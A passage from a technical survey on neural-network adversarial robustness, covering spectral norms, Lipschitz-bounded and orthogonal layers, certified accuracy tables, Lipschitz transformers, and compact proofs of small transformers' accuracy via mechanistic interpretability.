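| PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 40.4% (79.2%) | 39.3% (77.5%) | 36.5% (66.3%) |
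| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 37.7% (78.2%) | 37.9% (73.3%) | 37.2% (75.4%) |
| WideResNet-34-20, CIFAR-10 | 36.5% (75.4%) | 39.2% (76.4%) | 34.7% (72.4%) |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 29.6% (66.4%) | 27.0% (61.5%) | 12.0% (27.2%) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20.2% (56.0%) | 16.2% (48.4%) | 2.5% (42.4%) |

Yan and colleagues suggest that robustness may depend on the balance of the singular values as well as their size. The first row offers some support for this, because AdamW had the highest condition number and the lowest robust accuracy there, even though its spectral norms were the smallest of the three.

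AdamW's lower robust accuracy on PreActResNet-18 comes from its lower clean accuracy, not from a larger proportional drop under attack. The AdamW network kept 55% of its clean accuracy under attack, while the SGD and Muon networks kept 51%. On ViT-B, training with AdamW nearly failed. Because the three optimisers differ in so many respects, comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the condition number.

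Yan and colleagues also prove that Muon caps the spectral norm of every layer. Each step shrinks the weights by a factor of 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay, and then adds a matrix of spectral norm about η. A layer whose spectral norm starts below 1/λ can therefore never rise much above it. With λ = 0.0005, and allowing for Muon's approximations, the cap is about 2,200. The largest norms they measured were between about 1 and 55. Ten layers at the cap would have a product bound above 10³³, and Yan and colleagues say that the resulting guarantee is not a usable certificate.

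### When compression seems to help

Other papers argue instead that sparsity or compressibility makes networks more robust. Barsbey and colleagues cite examples by Guo, Balda, Liao and their co-authors. In several experiments covered here, compression also improved robustness in some cases. Differences in what the experiments held fixed explain some of these cases.

Group lasso is the clearest case. In most of their experiments, Barsbey and colleagues either fixed the Frobenius norm or used a version of the penalty that ignores scale. When they used the standard penalty on ResNet18, weak penalties slightly raised robust accuracy, and only stronger ones lowered it. The standard penalty shrinks the weights as well as concentrating them, so researchers who tried only weak penalties could conclude that sparsity improves robustness.

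CondLR fits the same explanation. It lowers the rank but keeps the remaining singular values nearly equal, so it compresses layers without giving them a dominant direction. Barsbey and colleagues also examined two pruning methods that others had designed for robustness. Neither method explicitly controls the layers' norms, but both produced networks with smaller norms than comparable pruned networks.

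The effect of sparsity on robustness also depends on the kind of sparsity and how the attacker's changes are measured. If an attacker may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, a unit's input can change by at most that amount times the sum of the unit's absolute weights. A weight vector of Euclidean length 1 with 100 equal entries of 0.1 has a sum of 10, while one with a single nonzero entry of 1 has a sum of 1. Setting individual weights to zero can therefore reduce this worst case even when the Frobenius norm stays the same. In Barsbey and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on individual weights offset the harm from concentrated neurons under this type of attack, but did nothing to offset the harm from concentrated spectra under Euclidean attacks.

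Two findings from Schotthöfer and colleagues need other explanations:

- When they computed perturbations on an ordinary VGG16 and applied them to compressed versions trained on the same aerial images, the low-rank network without any penalty reached 76.0% at the largest budget. The ordinary network reached 33.2%. Here the attacker did not know the compressed network's weights, so the result says little about how far a well-aimed change could move its output.
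- Under an attack called Mixup, the low-rank VGG16 without the penalty scored 39.0% on CIFAR-10 at the largest budget, against 16.1% for the ordinary network. With the penalty it scored 81.3%. Schotthöfer and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps against the rescaled images this attack uses, but they did not test the idea. It would not explain why low rank helped without the penalty.

Holding some quantities fixed therefore settles only part of the dispute. A method that compresses a network may also shrink its weights, flatten its remaining spectrum or make the network unfamiliar to the attacker, so robustness may rise or fall overall.

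### Robust accuracy is not a certificate

All the robust accuracies in these experiments are upper limits, because an attack can miss harmful changes to the input that exist. Yan and colleagues ran two attacks with the same budget on the same PreActResNet-18 networks. Under one attack, robust accuracy was 43.4% for the networks trained with SGD and 42.8% for those trained with Muon. Under the other, it was 40.8% and 39.7%. Many of the figures for low-rank networks come from FGSM, which takes only one step and is weaker than attacks that take many.

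A working attack should also succeed more often as its budget grows. For a ViT that Barsbey and colleagues trained adversarially, robust accuracy fell from 51.0% to 17.9% and then to 1.9% as the allowed change per pixel rose from 2/255 to 8/255 and then to 16/255. Under a ten-step attack on VGG16, the robust accuracy of CondLR with τ = 0.1 and half the parameters removed fell only from 59% to 55% as the budget rose from 0.16 to 0.30, while that of the ordinary network fell from 50% to 32%. CondLR's average robust accuracy at these budgets had a standard deviation of 5 to 8 points between training runs. The compressed network may be that much harder to fool, but such a small drop can also mean that the attack's gradients stopped being useful. A stronger attack could reveal that failure, but only a proof could rule out every harmful change within the budget.

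## Certificates computed for networks trained to have small norms

The margin certificate rules out every harmful change within its radius, but after ordinary training this radius is usually too small to be useful. Training can instead keep the product of the layers' spectral norms small and make the margins large relative to that product.

Brau and colleagues illustrate the difference on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but moving the image a distance of 0.07 towards the decision boundary reduced the margin to zero. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

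### What each method does to the spectrum

Several methods reduce a layer's spectral norm to a chosen limit, but they differ in what they do to the other singular values. The table shows the results of applying three of them, with a limit of 1, to the spiked layer (one singular value of 7 and 99 of 0.718).

| Method | Singular values afterwards | Stable rank | Typical sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
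| None | one of 7, 99 of 0.718 | 2.04 | 1 |
| Spectral normalisation | one of 1, 99 of 0.103 | 2.04 | 0.14 |
| Capping | one of 1, 99 of 0.718 | 52 | 0.72 |
| Orthogonalisation | 100 of 1 | 100 | 1 |

Spectral normalisation divides the matrix by σ1, and weight decay shrinks all singular values in proportion, so neither changes the concentration. Capping lowers only the singular values above the limit. Orthogonalisation sets every singular value to 1, which removes the concentration.

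All three methods in the table give the layer a spectral norm of 1, so the product bound is the same for each, but the margins can differ. If a signal has no component along the top direction of three normalised spiked layers in a row, about a thousandth of its length remains, which leaves almost no margin. The certified radius is the margin divided by the bound, so concentration can shrink the radius even when the bound stays at 1.

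*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) cites an objection to flattening by Miyato and colleagues, that pushing all singular values towards 1 limits the information a spectrum can hold. The paper's method, spectral soft cap, approximates capping the singular values without a singular value decomposition. It uses the fact that WWᵀW has the same singular directions as W, with the singular values cubed. The method first computes X = W − αWWᵀW, then replaces W with X + αXXᵀX. This changes large singular values much more than small ones. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 becomes 0.973, while one of 0.1 barely changes.

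Newhouse and colleagues choose α so that this shrinkage offsets the largest increase in spectral norm that one step of the Muon optimiser can cause. They prove that the norm then never exceeds the limit. The proof does not cover AdamW, because nothing limits the spectral norm of its updates. For AdamW, they propose "spectral hammer", which resets only the largest singular value after each step. This does not guarantee that the norm stays within the limit, because several singular values can grow in the same step.

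A penalty in the training loss controls the norms less strictly. Parseval networks are trained with a penalty on the squared Frobenius norm of WᵀW − I, which pushes every singular value towards 1. With a suitable step size, one gradient step on this penalty changes each singular value σ to 1.5σ − 0.5σ³, as in the simplest Newton–Schulz iteration. A few such steps leave the layer only close to orthogonal, so a certificate must still use the layers' actual norms.

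Training can also penalise the product bound directly. The bound's gradient acts only on the top singular value of each layer, at least while that value is clearly larger than the second. Kuang and colleagues add μ times the bound to the loss and periodically multiply μ by the ratio of the current bound to the target, so μ grows while the bound is above the target. On MNIST, networks that combined this penalty with cosine and sine activations had the lowest training loss of six methods at seven of ten target bounds, although test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% throughout. In autoencoders, which compress images and reconstruct them, the same combination gave a training error 12–24% below that of principal component analysis.

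### Orthogonal layers and suitable activations

There are two main ways to keep a matrix exactly orthogonal during training. One is to compute it from unconstrained parameters, for example as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is orthogonal for any square matrix θ. In two dimensions, this exponential is a rotation by an angle the parameters determine. The other is to start with an orthogonal matrix and multiply it by a small rotation at every training step.

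Orthogonal layers have no direction that they stretch most, so misalignment between layers does not loosen the product bound, but the ReLUs between them still can. For example, the function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each of the two weight matrices has a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound is 2. With both norms limited to 1, this network can produce only |x|/2, which halves the margin.

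The MaxMin activation avoids this by sorting its inputs in pairs, which changes their order but not their values. Wherever the order stays the same, it acts as a permutation matrix. If all weight matrices are square and orthogonal, the Jacobian is a product of orthogonal matrices, so all its singular values are 1. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) credits Anil and colleagues with showing that this combination makes the product bound tight.

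ReLUs can also work if the layer adds its input directly to its output. A convex potential layer computes x − 2Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b)/σ1², which never increases the distance between two inputs. With W = 1 and b = 0, this is x − 2 ReLU(x) = −|x|, whose slope has magnitude 1 everywhere except at 0. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that networks of this general kind can approximate any scalar function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 on a bounded region.

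### Training for large margins

A small Lipschitz constant does not give a useful certificate if the margins are close to zero, so the training loss also has to encourage large margins. In 2018, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama did this by subtracting √2 · Lε from the correct class's logit during training, where ε is the target radius and L is a computed bound on the Lipschitz constant. After the subtraction, the correct class has the highest logit only if its certified radius is at least ε.

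GloRo, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021, adds an extra class meaning "not certified". The logit for this class is the runner-up's logit plus √2 · Lε, so it is the largest exactly when the prediction has a certified radius below ε. Training applies the usual loss to all the classes, and can reduce it by widening margins or by lowering L. Kuang and colleagues point to a side finding in that work, that the product bound, which is usually loose, became tight when the network was trained to reduce it. They attribute this to the spare weights in a large network.

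More recent losses increase margins more selectively. EMMA sets the handicap according to which class is the runner-up for each image. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reduces the reward for margins already well above the target, arguing that Lipschitz-bounded networks have too little capacity to learn large margins.

*LiST* (2026) similarly argues that fixing the constant at 1 often prevents the margins that certification needs. The scale of the outputs cannot be the whole explanation, because dividing the logits by L would reduce the constant to 1 without changing any certified radius. But scale does affect training, because small logits count as low confidence under the usual loss. For any classifier, the certified radii of two images with different predicted classes also cannot add up to more than the distance between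 the images.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table shows certified accuracy at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. The figures come from *LipNeXt*, whose network has the best results in this line of work. The other networks are Cayley, AOL (almost-orthogonal layers), SLL (a generalisation of convex potential layers), LiResNet and BRONet (from the work on logit annealing).

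| Network on CIFAR-10 | Control of the layers | Clean | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | orthogonal | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL (2022) | nearly orthogonal | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL (2023) | nearly orthogonal | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet (2024) | penalty on the bound | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet (2025) | orthogonal | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
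| LipNeXt (2026) | orthogonal | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt with generated images | orthogonal | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

These radii are small. A change of length 0.14 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image alters each value by less than one of the 255 brightness steps.

Much of the recent progress came from data. Without extra images, a LipNeXt with 256 million parameters had lower certified accuracy at radius 0.42 than one with 64 million (43.3% against 45.9%), although its clean accuracy was higher. Adding images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, allowed larger networks to improve. The same images also nearly eliminated the differences between earlier methods. Seven ways of controlling the layers gave certified accuracy between 76.4% and 78.3% at radius 0.14, and a penalty on the bound came within 0.2 points of the best orthogonal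 method. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement that doubling the training set adds about 5% certified accuracy.

*LipNeXt* also reports that AOL, SLL and convex potential layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of training, although they are not constrained to be. Training for large certified radii thus tends to remove spectral concentration by itself. This agrees with Kuang and colleagues' theorem that, for a deep linear network computing the identity function, the product bound is exact only if every layer has a flat spectrum.

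LipNeXt could grow to two billion parameters because its operations are simple. The LipNeXt paper proves that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. Instead of ordinary convolutions, the network therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes channels with square orthogonal matrices. Each training step multiplies a matrix by an approximate rotation, so small errors in orthogonality accumulate. These are corrected after every pass through the data by computing the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ and replacing W with UVᵀ. Muon applies the same operation to its weight updates rather than to the weights.

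On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt reached a certified accuracy of 41.2% at radius 0.14, with 57.0% clean accuracy. A second version, trained for radius 1, reached a certified accuracy of 22.4% at that radius, with 41.0% clean accuracy. The previous best certified accuracy for a Lipschitz-bounded network at radius 1 was 14.2%.

Randomised smoothing does better at both radii. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter already reported certified accuracies of 37% at radius 1 and 49% at radius 0.5. A certificate for radius 0.5 also holds at 0.14, so the accuracy there is at least 49%. *LipNeXt* notes, however, that smoothing takes so much computation that most evaluations have used at most 1,000 images.

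Smoothing has also improved since 2019. Many systems now remove most of the noise with a diffusion model before classifying the image. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found that errors in this step can make images differ from those the classifier was trained on, and they trained the classifier on the most harmful errors. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose the noise level separately for each image, because no single level works well at both small and large radii. One smoothed model picks the level and a second classifies the image. The certified radius is the smaller of the radii for these two decisions. The method adds about 60% to the computation. On CIFAR-10, it improved on earlier methods with adjustable noise by a relative 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75.

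### How far certificates fall short of the truth

Certified accuracy is a lower limit on a network's true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper limit. The two can be far apart. BRONet's accuracy was 68.8% under an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 2/255. The Euclidean length of such a change is at most 0.43, slightly more than the radius of 0.42 at which BRONet has a certified accuracy of 42.5%. Its true accuracy against these changes is therefore between about 42% and 68.8%.

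Software errors can make a certificate false. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues built a certifier with a machine-checked proof of correctness and found exploitable flaws in GloRo's published code. In one demonstration, that code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks succeeded within that distance. Low-precision arithmetic raises a similar concern for LipNeXt, because rounding leaves its matrices only approximately orthogonal.

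### A bound 500 times smaller at equal accuracy

Newhouse and colleagues compared two small CIFAR-10 classifiers, each with about 45% clean accuracy. The one trained with Muon and spectral soft cap had a product bound of 15.2, compared with 7,618.8 for the one trained with AdamW and weight decay.

Both figures are based on measuring a vector by the root mean square of its entries. With 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, the corresponding Euclidean bounds are about 0.87 and 435. A margin of 1 would give a certified radius of 0.82 for the first network and 0.0016 for the second.

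Rescaling the logits could remove the ratio of 500, so the ratio alone does not show that the network with the smaller bound is more robust. The attacks on 2,000 test images are better evidence. That network needed larger perturbations to fool, and its accuracy fell more gradually as the attack budget grew. Its average probability for the correct class started lower but declined slowly, while the other network's dropped sharply. The two networks differed in both optimiser and constraint, so the comparison does not separate the effects of the two.

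### Why attention needs special treatment

Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, as an example with two tokens shows. The tokens have the values t and c, and all weight matrices equal 1. The first token's output is an average of t and c, with weights proportional to e^(t²) and e^(tc). At t = 0, its derivative with respect to t is c²/4 + 1/2. This is 25.5 for c = 10 and about 2,500 for c = 100, so no single constant bounds the derivative for all inputs.

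One way to bound attention is to compute its weights from distances between tokens instead of products, but the bound gets worse for longer sequences. The earlier LipsFormer architecture uses a scaled cosine similarity. Newhouse and colleagues keep the products but divide them by the dimension d instead of the usual √d. Products of random vectors typically grow like √d, while those of perfectly aligned vectors grow like d. With this scaling, the attention operation has a Lipschitz constant of 1 as long as its inputs have a root-mean-square size of at most 1. Newhouse and colleagues also remove layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector and can amplify changes without limit when the vector's entries are almost equal.

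Residual connections also make the bound grow quickly with depth. A transformer normally computes x + block(x), so even a block with Lipschitz constant 1 can double the bound. Doubling at each of 24 blocks would give a bound of about 17 million. Newhouse and colleagues instead use a weighted average of x and block(x), which keeps the bound at 1 if every block has a constant of at most 1.

They then trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text. Accuracy in the table is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly.

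| Limit on each layer's norm | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 (soft cap) | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| none (ordinary transformer) | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |

Matching the ordinary transformer's accuracy of 39.4% therefore required a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. The bound grows so fast because a norm limit of 16 per weight matrix allows a feed-forward block, which has two such matrices, a constant of up to 16 × 16 = 256. Even with averaging, 24 of these blocks would give a bound above 10²⁵. Attention blocks add much more because their constants depend on how large the activations could become, and the limit on activation size also grows from block to block.

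The largest activation that Newhouse and colleagues observed in this model, over a batch of 393,000 tokens, was 160, so the model evidently operates far from the worst case that the bound allows. But small activations on a sample of text do not rule out large changes on other inputs. The constraints also let the models train stably without layer normalisation, while the same architecture without limits on its weights failed to train.

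Small transformers fared better. One with about 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text. Even a low bound is of limited use for language, because it concerns small changes to token vectors, and replacing one word with another changes a vector a lot. Brau and colleagues mention a certificate for text classifiers that is based on the number of edits to the text. They know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

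### Do any certificates use entropy or stable rank?

The Lipschitz certificates above use only two properties of a network, its margins and an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. The same is true of those in Brau and colleagues' tutorial, which covers ten years of work. None of them uses spectral entropy or stable rank, though the tutorial may omit a published certificate that does.

Computation time is not the only obstacle to using the full spectrum in certificates. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (Margaryan and Hamelryck, 2026) uses layers in which each row of the weight matrix is a shifted copy of the one above. The singular values of such a matrix are the magnitudes of its Fourier coefficients, so the whole spectrum takes very little computation. The paper's certificates still use only the largest singular value, and it presents the resulting radii as diagnostics,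 not as guarantees of robustness.

Stable rank affects how quickly one can compute an upper bound on σ1. Power iteration can underestimate σ1, so Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, whose estimates approach σ1 from above. Gram iteration starts with G = W and repeatedly replaces G with GᵀG, which squares every singular value. After k rounds, the 2^k-th root of G's Frobenius norm is an upper bound on σ1.

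This bound exceeds σ1 by a factor that depends only on k and the stable rank of G. For the spiked layer, where σ1 is 7, the bound starts at 10 and falls to 7.02 after one round. For the flat layer, it also starts at 10 but is still about 7% too high after five rounds. The calculation is unnecessary for a layer that is orthogonal by construction, because its spectral norm is known to be 1.

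## A proof about one small transformer that uses its dominant direction

The certificates in the previous section use only the largest singular value of each layer. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers whose attention depends almost entirely on one dominant singular direction. They worked out what that direction does and used it to prove lower bounds on how often the models answer correctly.

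### The task and the models

Each model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest, so there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. It has one layer with a single attention head, and it represents each number as a vector with 32 entries. It has about 8,300 weights, with no feed-forward block, layer normalisation or bias terms.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. The models' average accuracy over all possible inputs was 99.92%.

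Because the architecture is so simple, a model's logits come from three parts:

- The attention (QK) circuit decides how much weight each of the four numbers gets. It compares the last number in the sequence, called the query, with every number in the sequence, called the keys. Each comparison produces a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights proportional to e^score.
- The copying (OV) circuit turns each number into a contribution to the 64 logits. The model averages these contributions using the attention weights.
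- The direct path adds a contribution from the last number alone, bypassing attention.

Apart from small effects of the numbers' positions, each part amounts to a 64 × 64 table that is the product of some of the model's weight matrices. The attention table, for example, is the product of the query embeddings, the query matrix, the key matrix and the key embeddings. Deleting the effect of position on the attention scores barely changed the average accuracy.

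### What the dominant direction does

The largest singular value of the attention table is about 7,800 on average, and the second largest is about 13. At most 32 singular values can be non-zero, because the vectors have only 32 entries. A table with these values has a stable rank below 1.0001 and an effective rank below 1.5.

The dominant direction's query-side singular vector has 64 entries, all close to 1/8, so the scores hardly depend on the query. The entries of its key-side singular vector rise steadily with the number, so larger numbers get higher scores. After the usual division by √32, each increase of 1 in a number raises its score by about 1.24, which multiplies its attention weight by 3.4.

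For the sequence 10, 50, 23, 48, this gives 50 about 92% of the attention and 48 nearly all the rest. The copying circuit then raises the logit of 50 the most, because a number contributes on average about 22 more to its own logit than to the others. Copying is unreliable only for the smallest numbers, up to about 6, and all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of sequences.

The proof also needs the singular vectors, because the singular values alone do not determine any of this. Shuffling the columns of the attention table would leave its singular values unchanged, but the model would attend to the wrong numbers.

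### From every input to a few thousand cases

Each proof consists of a program and a theorem. The program takes a model's weights and returns a number, and the theorem states that, for any model with this architecture, this number is at most the model's accuracy. Running the program on a particular model completes the proof for that model. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that run. Their theorems assume exact arithmetic, and they leave bounding the effect of rounding errors to future work.

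The simplest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations.

A shorter proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This is enough because the model averages the copying contributions, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them alone. The proof also assumes the most harmful order of the numbers. Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than checking every input.

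The sub-cubic proofs cannot check every triple of numbers, so they rely on how attention works. If the largest number exceeds the others by a large enough gap, the others get little attention, and the proof can assume that they all make the most harmful copying contribution. The proof counts sequences with a smaller gap as wrong. These make up about 6.9% of sequences in the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely.

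Sub-cubic proofs also bound different parts of the model separately, so they may combine worst cases that come from different inputs and can never occur together, which loosens the overall bound. Gross and colleagues reduce this effect by moving the average of one part into the other before bounding them, so that only the variation around the average is bounded separately. Without this step, the guaranteed accuracy falls from 0.702 to 0.349.

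### Keeping the dominant direction and bounding the rest

The low-rank attention proof goes further and avoids computing the full attention table. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Find the dominant direction of the attention table from its four factors, without multiplying them out.
2. Keep the dominant piece, σ1u1v1ᵀ, exactly. For any query, this piece gives a definite score difference between any two keys.
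3. Find a number δ such that the remainder can change the difference between two scores in the same row by at most δ.
4. Assume that the remainder always works against the largest number by the full δ, and compute the least attention that this number can then receive.
5. Check whether the correct logit still comes out on top, with worst-case contributions from the other parts. Count the sequences for which it does.

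One way to carry out step 3 is to use the spectral norm. The difference between two entries in a row comes from multiplying the table by a vector with one entry of 1 and one of −1. This vector has length √2, so δ can be √2 times the spectral norm of the remainder. With a norm of 13, δ is about 18, or 3.3 after dividing by √32. Each increase of 1 in a number adds 1.24, so in the worst case the remainder could cancel a lead of 2 but not a lead of 3.

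The table gives the average guarantee over the 151 models:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ |
| Low-rank attention | 0.675 | 2²² |
| Low-rank attention, singular values only | 0.284 | 2²² |
| Low-rank direct path | 0.633 | 2²¹ |
| Low-rank direct path, singular values only | 0.0000034 | 2²¹ |

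Reducing the attention table to its dominant direction lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than three percentage points, but it saves no computation in a model this small. It would with a larger vocabulary, but only in the attention part, because Gross and colleagues found no similar shortcut for copying. Copying cannot depend on a single direction. In a table of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same vector, so at most two different outputs can score highest across all the rows.

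Bounding the remainder by singular values alone gives much weaker results. Bounding the direct path this way gives a guarantee that covers only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These are presumably sequences that repeat a single number, for which the algorithm skips the worst-case steps. The direct path's actual entries are only about 2.5 in size, so the guarantee is weak because the bound is loose.

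The fall to 0.284 for attention probably has more than one cause. Gross and colleagues plotted the guarantee, as a fraction of the true accuracy, against the ratio of the largest singular value to the second largest. For proofs that bound the remainder by its spectral norm, their fitted line gives about 0.56 at the average ratio of 620. The 0.284 figure may be lower partly because it was obtained without the averaging trick.

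In the same plot, models whose attention table was closer to rank one tended to get better bounds from proofs of the same kind. The effect was modest. Raising the ratio from 500 to 750 added about 0.05 to the bound, and the ratio explained 41% of the variation in bounds between models.

### Row differences

Better proofs replace the norm in step 3 with a bound on row differences. Softmax weights do not change when every score in a row rises by the same amount, so only differences within a row matter. For a product AB, the largest difference within a row is at most

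max over rows r of Σₖ |A_rk| · (largest entry − smallest entry in row k of B).

For example, let A be the single row (3, −1) and let B have rows (1, 2) and (5, 5.5). The product AB is (−2, 0.5), whose entries differ by 2.5. The row-difference bound is 3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5. The norm bound, √2 times the length of A times the spectral norm of B, is about 35. The norm bound is much larger because the second row of B has large entries, even though they are nearly equal and hardly affect the difference.

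### Errors that compound

The proofs that require the least computation never multiply the weight matrices together. Instead, Gross and colleagues separated the top two directions from each set of embeddings and the top direction from each of the query and key matrices. Expanding the product of the resulting sums gives 35 rank-one products, which the proof computes exactly, and one product of four leftover matrices that look like random noise.

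The next table shows bounds on the largest row difference in this last product for the model studied most closely. Increasing a number by 1 adds about 7 before the division by √32, and the right-hand column uses this rate to convert each bound into the lead that an error of that size could cancel.

| Bound on the leftover product | Row difference | Lead it could cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, with all four matrices multiplied | 1.85 | 0.3 |
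| Row differences, with the four combined into two | 7.94 | 1.1 |
| √2 × spectral norm of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| √2 × Frobenius norm of the product | 17 | 2.4 |
| √2 × product of the four spectral norms | 43 | 6 |
| Row differences, one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| √2 × product of the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 390 |

The actual error is harmless, but the last bound is six times the dominant direction's effect over the whole range from 0 to 63. The spectral norms of the four matrices multiply to about 30, while their product has a spectral norm of 7.6. The gap comes from misaligned directions, which also loosen the product bound for ordinary networks. Row differences give a tighter bound than norms for two matrices, but they become loose when applied to all four in turn, because each step assumes that all the errors add up in the most harmful way.

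Because of this looseness, the bound allows an error large enough to cancel a lead of 14. A proof can then cover only the sequences whose largest number leads by 15 or more, about 36% of the total. The proof that bounds attention one matrix at a time guarantees an average accuracy of 0.316.

Gross and colleagues call such errors structureless because they found no pattern in them that a proof could use. When they replaced the entries of the four matrices with random draws, the largest row difference was about 1.3, not far below the real 1.85. This suggests that the errors mostly cancel, as noise does, but doesn't prove it. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up across layers. If so, a proof must either do the full multiplication or accept a weak bound.

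They suggest estimating typical errors instead of assuming the worst case, though such an estimate would not be a guarantee. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) pursues a related idea for networks with random weights and lists trained networks as a key remaining challenge.

### Longer inputs and other tasks

The cubic proof also works on longer inputs. For models that find the largest of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, it guarantees average accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, in under two minutes. Checking every sequence of 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. These transformers still have a single attention head, however, so the results don't test the proof on larger models.

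*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applies the approach to networks with one hidden layer that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. It uses an idealised network, built from an explanation of the real one, in place of a dominant singular direction. A program computes a lower bound on the idealised network's margin and an upper bound on the distance between the two networks' logits. The real network must be right on any input where the first bound is larger than the second. This resembles the margin certificate, except that it compares two networks on the same input instead of one network on two inputs.

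The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, and it ran about three times as fast as checking all 14,400 input pairs. For about half of the networks it guaranteed nothing. Many of these turned out not to work as the explanation described, so the failed proofs revealed a real gap in understanding. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network.

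Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Unlike the transformers of Gross and colleagues, it has ReLU units (512 of them). They found that the units together approximate an integral, each contributing the area of one rectangle under a curve. Because the curve's slope never exceeds 2, they could bound the approximation error without trying every input. The bounds were between 48% and 70% of the integral's size, while the actual errors were between 3% and 5%. These figures concern one part of the network and do not bound its accuracy.

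Compounding errors become a problem again in larger models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to automate the proofs with a crosscoder, a separately trained network that describes a model's activations in all layers as combinations of shared features. Any mismatch between this description and the actual activations carries over to the next layer, where the proof multiplies it by that layer's Lipschitz constant and adds a new error. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the resulting bound on the whole model is vacuous. The method gives an informative bound only within a single feed-forward layer, and the paper states that the procedure is not yet practical for large models.

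Related work has the same limit. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) says that this line of proofs and a method that finds circuits with provable guarantees are both confined to small models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automated solvers to check claims about individual circuits and does not aim to verify arbitrary language models.

### Guaranteed accuracy and certified radius

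A guaranteed accuracy of 0.95 means that the model answers at least 95% of all possible inputs correctly. It neither implies nor follows from a certified radius, which covers only small changes to one input and does not show that the prediction is correct.

The accuracy proof is stronger in one respect. It divides the inputs into groups and shows that the model is right on every input in the groups that pass, so no attacker can find an error there. Gross and colleagues point out that this also gives an accuracy bound for any other distribution of inputs. But the proof guarantees nothing about the remaining groups, and an attacker may choose inputs from them. The cubic proof leaves about 790,000 sequences uncovered on average, although the models get only about 13,000 wrong.

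The accuracy proof is possible because a formula gives the right answer for every input. No such formula exists for photographs, so image certificates show only that a prediction does not change. An image classifier should ignore small disturbances to its input, but this transformer should not ignore a change from 50 to 51, which may alter the correct answer.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to combining the two kinds of guarantee. It certifies that an attention mechanism found at one input persists throughout a bounded neighbourhood of that input. Its analysis preserves the multiplication of queries and keys instead of reducing attention to a single Lipschitz constant. The paper demonstrates multi-layer certification only on a synthetic transformer with up to four layers, and it does not cover replacing one token with another.
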